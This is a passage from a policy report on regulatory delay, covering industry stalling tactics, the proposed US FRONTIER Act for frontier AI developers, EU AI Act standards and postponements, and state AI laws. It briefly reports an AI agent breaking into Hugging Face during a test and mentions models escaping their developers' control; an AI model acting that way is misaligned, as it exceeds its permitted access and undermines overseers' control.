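The last three items on this list would all help a company that wanted delay, though delay itself is not listed. Smith and colleagues credit the campaign with helping to change the EU's treaties. A protocol to the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam required the Commission to minimise the burdens of its laws on businesses, governments and citizens. The Commission introduced its impact assessment system a few years later.

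BAT wanted the change, but its influence may not have been decisive. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was already recommending this kind of analysis in 1995, and the British government had been pressing for lighter regulation for years. The system the Commission adopted also covers social and environmental effects, which is more than BAT had asked for. It did not protect the company permanently, since the EU adopted a much stricter tobacco products law in 2014 after a full impact assessment.

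The case is still useful because the company's internal documents record what it hoped to gain. In public, BAT and its allies could argue for better regulation, as did many people with no stake in tobacco, and nobody could have told the two groups apart by their arguments alone.

### Telling delay from correction

A comment that delays a rule may also be right. In 2007 carmakers petitioned the car safety agency about its list of child seats for crash tests. The agency had mistakenly let the list go out of date, and the carmakers said they could no longer buy the seats they needed to prove that their cars complied. They asked for more flexibility, which would also have saved them trouble.

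Even a firm's most obvious requests are weak evidence of its motive. Suppose that one in five of the firms commenting on a rule mainly wants delay. Nearly all of these firms (95%) ask for a longer comment period, but so do half of the others, because they need the time. The chance that a firm asking for an extension is stalling is then only about a third:

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

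Now suppose one of the firms that asked also kept back a finished study until the agency had closed its record. If 40% of stalling firms would do this and only 5% of the others, the chance that this firm is stalling rises to almost 80%:

0.32 × 0.40 / (0.32 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.05) ≈ 0.79

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates behavior that makes little sense unless the firm wants delay. Timing can be evidence of that motive, as in the chromium case. A letter that arrives on the last day of the comment period is not enough by itself, since lawyers often work up to a deadline. It is stronger evidence if the firm had the information a year earlier and officials had asked for it.

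Repeated requests for data that the agency has already supplied can also suggest that a firm wants delay. A firm that asks again because the first file was incomplete will usually name what is missing. If it asks for the same file three times and never says what is wrong with it, it probably does not need the data. Researchers can check this in the agency's public files, though few seem to have done so systematically. They could also look at what a firm does once the agency accepts its objection. A firm that wants delay rather than a correction will probably raise a new objection of about the same size.

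A firm's internal documents are the best evidence that it slowed a rule, but they rarely become public without a lawsuit, a bankruptcy or a leak. The known cases therefore come mostly from industries that have faced lawsuits, such as tobacco and chemicals, and these cases may be worse than average. The documents can also overstate a firm's influence. A lobbyist who tells his employer that he delayed a rule by a year may be claiming credit for a delay that OIRA or the agency's own lawyers caused.

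An agency would have to respond to a firm's objections even if it could prove that the firm only wanted delay. If the firm points out a real error in the RIA, the agency has to fix it, and a court reviewing the rule will consider the error, not the firm's motive.

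## US federal rules for frontier AI developers

Federal law does not yet require any oversight of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The most developed proposal to change that is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Some of its duties would bind developers directly under the statute, while others would take effect only after the Commerce Department wrote a rule.

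### What the bill would require

The bill covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of the computing used. It has three levels of duties:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell Commerce about serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, called a frontier AI framework, and hire an outside auditor each year to check that it does. "Large" means over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
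- A very large one, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO). This is a private body, licensed by Commerce, that judges whether the company's precautions are good enough.

Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to issue three rules through notice and comment. The rules would set minimum requirements for frameworks, govern the licensing of IVOs, and specify which changes to a model or framework are large enough to require a new disclosure.

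A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a post that the bill creates in its list of definitions, would be responsible for all three rules. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this person without a Senate vote, which could save months. But the bill gives the office no budget and no special hiring powers. The only fee the office can charge covers the cost of registering large developers.

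An earlier draft offered more money. Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, notes that it would have authorized $100 million a year through fiscal year 2029 for Commerce's existing AI testing center. Unless Congress funds the new office separately, Commerce would have to take staff and money from its other work.

At the average cost in the CBO survey, three full RIAs would be cheap, totaling less than $4 million in today's money. They would also take 6.6 staff-years inside the agency, so finishing them in six months would require about 13 people from the first day, plus lawyers and engineers.

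### Which duties wait for a rule

| Duty or power | When it starts | Does it need a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | At enactment | No |
| Emergency orders to suspend a model | At enactment | No |
| Ban on state laws on the same subjects | At enactment | No |
| Incident reports to Commerce within 72 hours | When Commerce sets up a reporting system, due in 180 days | No |
| Framework, yearly audit and registration | One year after enactment | No |
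| Assessment by an IVO | One year after Commerce licenses the first IVO that has room for a client | Yes |

If Commerce issues its rule late, the framework duty would still take effect on time, but it would be weaker. The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as risk thresholds and model security, but it does not set how strict the thresholds must be. Developers would decide that themselves until Commerce issues the minimum requirements.

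Even a finished rule might be hard to enforce. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that frameworks must conform to the minimum requirements. But the bill's section on frameworks does not mention those requirements, and the bill's fines apply to violations of that section. A developer could argue that Commerce cannot fine it for breaking the rule alone, though Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill.

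Developers would, however, have good reason to want the registration rules finished on time. After the first year, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. It cannot comply until Commerce has designed the form and set the fee, though a court would probably not punish it for failing to comply before then.

Delay could postpone verification by IVOs longer than any other part of the bill. If Commerce issued the licensing rule 180 days after enactment and licensed an IVO the same day, very large developers would need to hire one by day 545. If the rule took 401 days, the median for economically significant rules, the deadline would move to day 766, more than two years after enactment. Time spent processing the first license application would make both dates later. The bill sets no fixed date by which verification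 must begin.

The ban on state laws makes this delay more valuable to developers. Under the bill as introduced, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The word "new" is ambiguous, but Trahan's office says the clause targets laws that states have already passed.

Suppose state laws cost a developer $10 million a year and the federal requirements would cost $15 million a year. Suppose also that meeting the federal requirements would satisfy the state laws. If the bill removed the state laws at once, a year's delay in the federal requirements would save the developer $15 million. If the state laws stayed in force, the same delay would save only $5 million.

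### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the various parts of the original AI package could reach a floor vote in December.

By December the two sponsors no longer agreed on the text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

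The change most relevant to delay is that state laws more protective than the federal act would remain in force, according to a summary Trahan released on 19 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). A developer in a state with a strict law would then gain much less from a late federal rule. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

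If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but they will hold only 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and President Trump can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects pressure for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

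### Whether Commerce could meet the deadline

Two OIRA reviews and a comment period take 240 days if each runs to its normal limit (90 days per review and 60 days for comments). Commerce would then miss the deadline by 60 days even if it had all three drafts ready on the day the bill became law.

OIRA can work faster, and Commerce can allow less time for comments. The table gives three possible timetables, in days. The figures for hiring, drafting and answering comments are assumptions.

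| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the Under Secretary and first staff | 30 | 90 | 180 |
| Draft the rule and analysis | 60 | 180 | 365 |
| First OIRA review | 10 | 75 | 90 |
| Public comments | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Answer comments and revise | 30 | 120 | 240 |
| Second OIRA review | 10 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 170 | 600 | 1,025 |

The fast timetable finishes ten days before the deadline, but only if a new office can write three rules at once and nobody raises a difficult objection. Even the slow timetable is within the two to four years that Glicksman thought an agency normally needs.

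Agencies often miss deadlines like this one, as the Energy Department and the EPA did. The FRONTIER Act sets no consequence for missing the deadline. Someone could sue to force Commerce to act, but the court would probably just set a later deadline.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would set an even more optimistic deadline. It would give the Homeland Security Department 90 days to write rules requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their AI systems. OIRA may take up to 90 days for a single review.

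The Commerce Department's last attempt at a rule for frontier AI developers took more than ten months to reach the proposal stage. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the department to collect reports on the most powerful models. In September 2024, it proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies training models above 10^26 operations or running very large computing clusters. The reports would have covered training plans, security and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. It is unclear from these dates how much of the ten months Commerce spent on impact analysis.

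### How far AI could move in the meantime

AI systems may change a great deal while an agency writes a rule about them. If an ability doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

Measures of AI progress differ, so the table uses three assumed doubling times.

| Doubling time | Growth in 180 days | Growth in 401 days | Growth in 600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
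| 4 months | 2.8 times | 9.8 times | 30 times |
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.7 times | 7 times |
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 3.1 times |

With a four-month doubling time, a proposal written early in a 600-day process would describe models far weaker than those on sale when the rule came out. Opponents could then say the baseline was out of date and ask for a new analysis.

The bill would avoid some of this delay. King's main argument for it is that it does not write today's technical standards into law. Each IVO would propose its own testing methods and explain how it would keep them current, so Commerce would not need a new rule whenever the methods changed. This advantage would begin only after Commerce had finished the licensing rule.

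The 10^26 threshold is less flexible because Commerce could raise it by rule but could not lower it. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 0.75 × 10^26 in two years, and its developer could build it without being covered. King wants Congress to let Commerce move the threshold in either direction.

A bill can also become outdated before it becomes a rule. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a test. The bill would not have covered the breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), because it excludes structured tests and systems that a company has not offered to others. The FRONTIER Act does cover models in internal use, and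 it requires developers to report any "loss of control" incident. But it does not define the phrase, so Commerce and the developers would have to argue about what it means.

### Whether the rules would need a full RIA

OIRA would almost certainly review all three rules, because licensing private bodies to judge AI companies raises novel policy issues. Whether they also need a full RIA depends mainly on the $100 million threshold.

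The licensing rule is the most likely to qualify. If six companies had to hire an IVO, each would need to spend about $17 million a year on fees, staff and security for the total to reach $100 million. Delayed releases could bring the total to $100 million much more easily. If a new model would bring its developer an extra $5 billion a year, a one-week delay for an assessment would cost the developer about $96 million in sales. The bill does not require developers to wait for an IVO's approval before a release, but a developer could say that it would wait in practice.

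Benefits also count toward the $100 million threshold, so Commerce would find it hard to claim both that verification prevents disasters costing billions and that the rule is too small for a full RIA. The rule on disclosure after a model change is a better candidate for the shorter assessment, since it mostly determines how often companies publish reports.

The rule's estimated costs and benefits would depend on the baseline against which Commerce measured them. Some duties would bind developers even without a rule, and under OMB's 2003 manual, agencies should measure the effect of such duties against the world before the statute. Commerce would also have to decide what developers would do if the act removed the state laws they now follow. The estimated costs and benefits would be small if Commerce assumed that developers would keep publishing safety plans voluntarily, and larger if it assumed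 that they would stop.

Commerce would not have to consult a small-business panel, but it might have to analyze the effect on small firms, because some license applicants could be small.

### Estimating the benefit of preventing a catastrophe

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. To put a value on the rule, Commerce would have to estimate how likely such an incident is and how much the rule would reduce that likelihood.

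A break-even calculation gets around part of the problem. For a rule that costs $100 million a year, and at an assumed $13 million per life, the answers for different catastrophes are very far apart:

| Catastrophe | Value of the harm | Needed fall in the yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths | $663 million | 15 percentage points |
| Cyberattack causing $100 billion of damage | $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
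| One million deaths | $13 trillion | about 1 in 130,000 |

The result depends mostly on the worst case that Commerce's economists are willing to include, and they have little evidence to guide them. The rule looks like poor value if they consider only incidents just large enough to meet the definition, but including a small chance of a million deaths would give almost any effective rule benefits that exceed its costs.

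A short record without catastrophes would not help much in estimating the risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant, four years without one are consistent with any chance from zero to about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance is also unlikely to stay constant, because the models keep changing. The Commerce Department would have no data comparable to the blood samples that the EPA used for its rule on lead.

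It would also know little about how well the rule works. Nobody has a long record of IVO assessments to compare with later accidents. If an assessment finds a fault and the developer fixes it, nobody can observe whether the fix prevented a disaster.

The costs are easier to measure, but mainly for the developers, who know what a delayed release would lose them and how many engineers an assessment would occupy. The Commerce Department could survey them, which should be quick with so few companies. The survey might still need clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, because OMB presumes that questions sent to most of an industry reach at least ten respondents. A company could also refuse to share its figures on the ground that they are trade secrets.

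The bill also requires IVOs to judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and an expected loss of $150 billion would pass, even if a $1 million precaution would cut that loss by $10 billion. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the precaution, because it is worth far more than it costs.

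This test also helps anyone who wants to challenge the licensing rule, because it gives a court a reason to examine Commerce's economic analysis. The department would have to explain how a private body should estimate numbers that Commerce's own economists could not.

### Whether cost-benefit analysis could stop the rules

In early 2024 there were good reasons to think cost-benefit analysis would not stop a rule on frontier AI. Agencies often write the analysis after choosing the rule. OIRA rarely blocks a rule that the White House wants, and courts usually accept a debatable estimate if the agency gives a reason for it.

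Since *Loper Bright*, Commerce can no longer expect a court to accept its reading of vague phrases such as "loss of control". The ten-for-one order could require it to name 30 old rules for repeal to issue three new ones, unless it won an exemption, perhaps on national security grounds. The reinstated 2003 manual focuses on effects within the United States, so deaths abroad would count for less in the main estimate. Many agencies also now have fewer staff.

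Even so, the analysis alone would probably not stop these rules. Congress would have ordered Commerce to write them, so the department could not use uncertain benefits as grounds for refusing. The greater danger is that a White House that disliked the rules would cite the uncertainty as a reason for more study. An administration that wanted them could issue them much faster, as Commerce's interim rule on AI chips in November 2026 suggests.

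### Procedures that make the developer wait

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of frontier models. A developer that holds back a release until its review is over loses the profit it would have made in the meantime, which is about $19 million a week for a model that would add $1 billion a year. Because the reviews are voluntary, a developer can stop taking part if they become too slow. That puts pressure on the reviewers to work quickly, and possibly less thoroughly.

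The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to order a developer to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and disobeying it could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary finding and last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds.

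Even here, slow procedure could help the developer. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the developer can resume work, and the Secretary cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

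Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, has drafted its own bill, under which the government would need a court order to halt a model. The developer could keep using the model until a judge ruled, so it would benefit from a slow case. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but the government would need its evidence ready. The requirement would also let a judge catch a mistaken or politically motivated halt before it did any damage.

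A 45-day suspension of a safe model that earns $2 billion a year would cost its developer about $250 million. Leaving a dangerous model running would have a higher expected cost, $500 million, if it had a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm in those 45 days. Anthropic's approach makes more sense if wrongful orders are likely, and the FRONTIER Act's makes more sense if disasters can happen faster than a court can act.

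### What the industry has asked for

Large AI developers do not oppose every federal requirement. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act. That draft would also have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models, so the groups' support does not show whether they wanted the federal duties or the freedom from state ones.

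The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, wants a single national standard. Its chief economist estimated that blocking state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption. Commerce could not count that revenue as a benefit in an RIA, because a tax payment only transfers money between parties. It could count the economic growth that would generate the revenue, but it would first have to test CCIA's assumptions about adoption.

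These groups represent many kinds of technology company, so their positions are only a rough guide to what a particular frontier developer wants. A large developer may accept costly audits if its competitors must undergo them too, while a smaller one may prefer no rule.

Most documented efforts to hold back AI regulation have targeted the states. Tech companies pressed for federal limits on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. CCIA's president has also warned that an "overly restrictive approach" to federal policy "may invite legal challenge". These are open attempts to win a political argument, and they are not evidence that a developer has used an RIA or a comment period to stall a federal rule. Developers have had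 little opportunity to do so, because there has been little federal rulemaking on frontier AI.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could try to delay rule-making by asking for a longer comment period, submitting a new method of estimating catastrophic risk late in the process, or declining to share information about its costs. It could also sue over the licensing rule and ask for a stay. Without the rule, Commerce could not license an IVO, so no very large developer would have to hire one.

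The most effective delaying comment might be one that asks for a stricter rule. The bill allows Commerce to license only organizations independent of the AI industry, while King hopes that former engineers from major AI companies will staff them. A developer could urge Commerce to disqualify anyone who had recently worked in the industry. The request would sound responsible, and some safety groups might make it too. But it would leave fewer qualified applicants, which could delay the first license, and the duty to hire an IVO does not begin until a year after Commerce grants that license.

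## AI rules in the European Union and the US states

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but the European Union and several US states have. The supporting documents for two groups of duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 were late. The EU postponed one group of duties by a year or more, but the other began on time.

### High-risk systems and technical standards

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Others are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Providers must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

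The Act states these requirements in general terms. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that set out the technical details. The standards are voluntary, but a company that follows them gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the authorities assume that it meets the duties in the Act that the standards cover. A company that uses another method has to show that the method meets those duties.

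A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, drafts the standards. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies have 12 weeks to vote and send comments. The committee answers the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again before publication. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the standard against the Act. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

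CEN and CENELEC bring together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and hundreds of experts work on the AI standards. Companies can send staff through the national bodies, so a firm can help write the standard it will later follow. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, a group concerned with AI quality, writes that another 17 organizations can comment on drafts as partners or liaisons.

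### Why the standards were late

The Commission requested the standards more than a year before the AI Act was final, so the committee started work while the Act's text could still change. The original deadline was April 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to national governments. That month, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the standards would not be ready until 2026.

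Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources and the need for consensus in one of the largest European standards committees in memory. International standards also left out some of what the Act requires, so the committee had to start parts of the work from scratch. Elsewhere, Smith describes heated disputes over working methods and who could take part, as experts tried to balance speed against technical quality.

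Some drafts fell far behind schedule. The cybersecurity draft was due to enter public enquiry in August 2025 but did not do so until May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the standards by asking the committee to give six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also allowed the committee to publish a standard without the second vote if the first was positive. Two weeks earlier they had postponed any new project unrelated to the Act, according to the *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European trade union confederation, ETUC. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

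The first standard written for the Act, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Its public enquiry had opened about eight and a half months earlier, on 30 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. If that date is right, companies got their first presumption of conformity almost three and a half years after the Commission requested standards. The standard on risk management was still a draft in 2026, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

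There is no evidence that any firm raised repeated objections to cause delay, although a firm could have done so in a committee that works by consensus. Smith's explanations are enough to account for a long delay.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that frontier developers make. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

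The Act called for a code of practice to explain how to comply. Independent experts began drafting it at the end of September 2024 and took comments from about a thousand participants. The code was due by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published the final version on 10 July, almost ten weeks late. The duties began 23 days later, on 2 August.

The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose AI models began on time because the Act set the date and did not make it depend on the code of practice. Providers can show that they comply by following the code or by another method. They had some protection against the short notice because the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

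The high-risk duties could also have started without standards, because the standards are voluntary too. But that would have been harder for the companies concerned. Few companies make general-purpose models, and the largest can afford specialist lawyers and engineers. The high-risk duties cover companies in many industries, including small ones. Some of these companies need an outside body to approve their systems, and national governments were slow to appoint those bodies.

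The code was also easier to finish because a small group of experts drafted it and could settle a dispute by choosing a wording. The standards needed agreement from a large committee and votes from national bodies.

### The campaign to "stop the clock"

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. The companies included Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral. They wanted the pause to cover the duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and argued that unclear and overlapping EU rules made it harder for European companies to compete. The Commission replied within days that there would be no pause. Civil society groups also opposed one because it would leave people without the protection the Act had promised.

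The companies had a reasonable case on the high-risk duties. Suppose a provider spends €1 million on a compliance system before the standard is published, and there is a 40% chance the standard will make half of that work useless. Starting early then wastes €200,000 on average.

Their case became stronger in early 2026, when the Commission missed its own deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, said companies should get "the same breathing room" that policymakers had given themselves, according to IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*.

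The Commission had an alternative to delay when standards were late, because the Act lets it write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In April 2025 a Commission spokesman told Euronews that it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards left gaps.

The companies' case was much weaker for general-purpose models. The code came out a week after their letter, and a two-year pause would have freed developers from duties they could already meet.

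### The Omnibus

By November 2025 the Commission had changed its mind and proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package of amendments, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The amendments became law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start. Its recitals list the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the new dates.

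| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

The companies had asked for a delay of 24 months. They got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 for products and none for general-purpose models. A frontier developer therefore gained little from the Omnibus unless it also sells high-risk systems.

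The Commission had wanted the high-risk duties to start a set time after standards or other guidance became available, and no later than the dates in the table. That would have given companies on the standards committee a reason to work slowly, because each month of delay could have postponed their own duties by a month. The European Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

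The new dates leave some room for further delay in the standards. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long as the one on quality management, CEN and CENELEC will publish it in January 2027 and the Commission will list it in April, more than seven months before the first high-risk duties begin. But standards that are further behind could still miss that date. The EU has already postponed the duties once because standards were late, so it may find it hard to refuse a second time.

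For some systems, the postponement may in effect last much longer than 16 months. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to that system until its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. A company could therefore start selling hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting those duties. Software usually changes often, so many systems will lose the exemption sooner, but a company might put off an improvement to keep the exemption. Systems meant for public authorities will eventually have to comply even if their design stays the same.

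### No full impact assessment

The Commission did not write a full impact assessment for the Omnibus, so the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had none to review. The Commission described the amendments as technical and said there were no policy options that it could usefully compare. That claim is hard to accept, because the Parliament and the governments chose between two options when they replaced the Commission's flexible start dates with fixed ones. The Commission could also have compared a shorter delay, or common specifications with no delay.

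The Commission published a staff working document instead, and estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. That figure does not subtract what people lose if, for example, a faulty hiring system rejects them during the extra 16 months. The Commission did not expect the package to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the same duties would apply to the same systems. But the duties will start later, and under the test for waiting described earlier, the benefits lost in the meantime are the main drawback of a delay.

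The postponement may still have been worthwhile, since duties that companies do not know how to meet may bring few benefits. A full assessment could have tested this, but it could also have taken so long that the original duties took effect before the EU could change them. Without one, the amendments took about eight months from proposal to law.

Six days after the Commission proposed the AI amendments, the European Ombudsman criticized how it had prepared other urgent proposals. The *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025) covered three cases, on companies' supply chains, migrant smuggling and farm policy. In each, the Commission had skipped the impact assessment, citing urgency. The ombudsman found that the Commission had interpreted "urgent" too broadly, explained itself poorly and kept inadequate records, and that together these faults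 amounted to maladministration.

The Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on one another's work on the supply-chain proposal. In the farm case, the complainants say the Commission published its supporting evidence seven months after the law passed.

In reply, the Commission promised to record and explain such exceptions. In April 2026 it listed the grounds on which it might call a proposal urgent, including "political context creating a need for urgent action". Critics called the list too vague. The European Ombudsman closed the cases in June, but its *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) notes that the Commission had still not been clear about what it would do.

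The ombudsman did not examine the AI amendments, for which the Commission gave a different excuse. But here too, as with the Trump administration's quick repeals, officials did less analysis to loosen or postpone rules than they normally do to impose them.

### California's estimate for automated decisions

California has tried regulating AI through both agency rules and a statute. In November 2020 voters created a state privacy agency and told it to write rules on automated decisions. The agency spent four years preparing the rules before formally proposing them in November 2024, together with rules on cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them in September 2025, within the one-year limit. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

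The agency had to commission a standardized regulatory impact assessment because the rules would cost so much. Economists estimated that the package would cost businesses about $3.4 billion in its first year:

| Part of the package | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $369 million | None |
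| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

The estimate for automated decisions depended on two assumptions. The economists assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time, at $91.14 an hour, or about $27,300 on average. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law used such technology, so they averaged three scenarios, in which 25%, 50% and 100% of them did. That is the same as assuming 58%:

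0.583 × 52,326 × $27,342 ≈ $835 million

Rinehart (2025) objects to this averaging in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He prefers a separate best guess for the low, middle and high cases. He also thinks the hourly rates are too low for small businesses, which may have to hire consultants. Both objections are reasonable. The high scenario costs four times as much as the low one, and the average doesn't show how little the economists knew.

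Rinehart's own figures have problems, however. He puts the ten-year cost at $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions, using the official estimates and a 2% discount rate. The yearly figures in the table add up to only about a tenth of that:

risk assessments: $0.45–0.70 billion

automated decisions: $1.8–2.8 billion

Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed. For risk assessments in the first year, two gave 400 to 580 hours and the third gave 90 to 250, compared with the official figure of 120. He calls these estimates a "gut check". Nobody has compared them with what businesses actually spent, so they are not evidence that the official figure is wrong.

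In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules. The rules on automated decisions now apply only where technology replaces, or largely replaces, human judgment in an important decision, such as one about a job or loan. The agency dropped a planned right for people to opt out of extensive profiling and of the use of their data for training. Its estimate of the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules fell by 83%, to about $143 million.

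The first estimate may have contributed to these changes, but businesses, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom had also pressed for narrower rules. Either way, opponents could cite the estimate to say that the package would cost $3.4 billion, although more than half of that was for cybersecurity audits. As at the EPA, most of the rule-making time came before the formal proposal, and it is unclear how much of that time the assessment took.

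### The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature regulated frontier developers much faster than the state's privacy agency made its rules. Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect 94 days later, on the same day as the agency's rules. The comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because SB 53 affects far fewer companies and the legislature had already worked on a stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. But the legislature did not have to write an impact assessment or answer public comments.

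New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed on 19 December 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, which she signed in March 2026, brought it close to California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look like a coordinated set because they share definitions and core duties and each adds something new.

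| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| What developers must do | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Also have an independent auditor check their safety practices |
| What the state must provide | A way to receive incident reports | An oversight office | Not auditors, whom developers hire |

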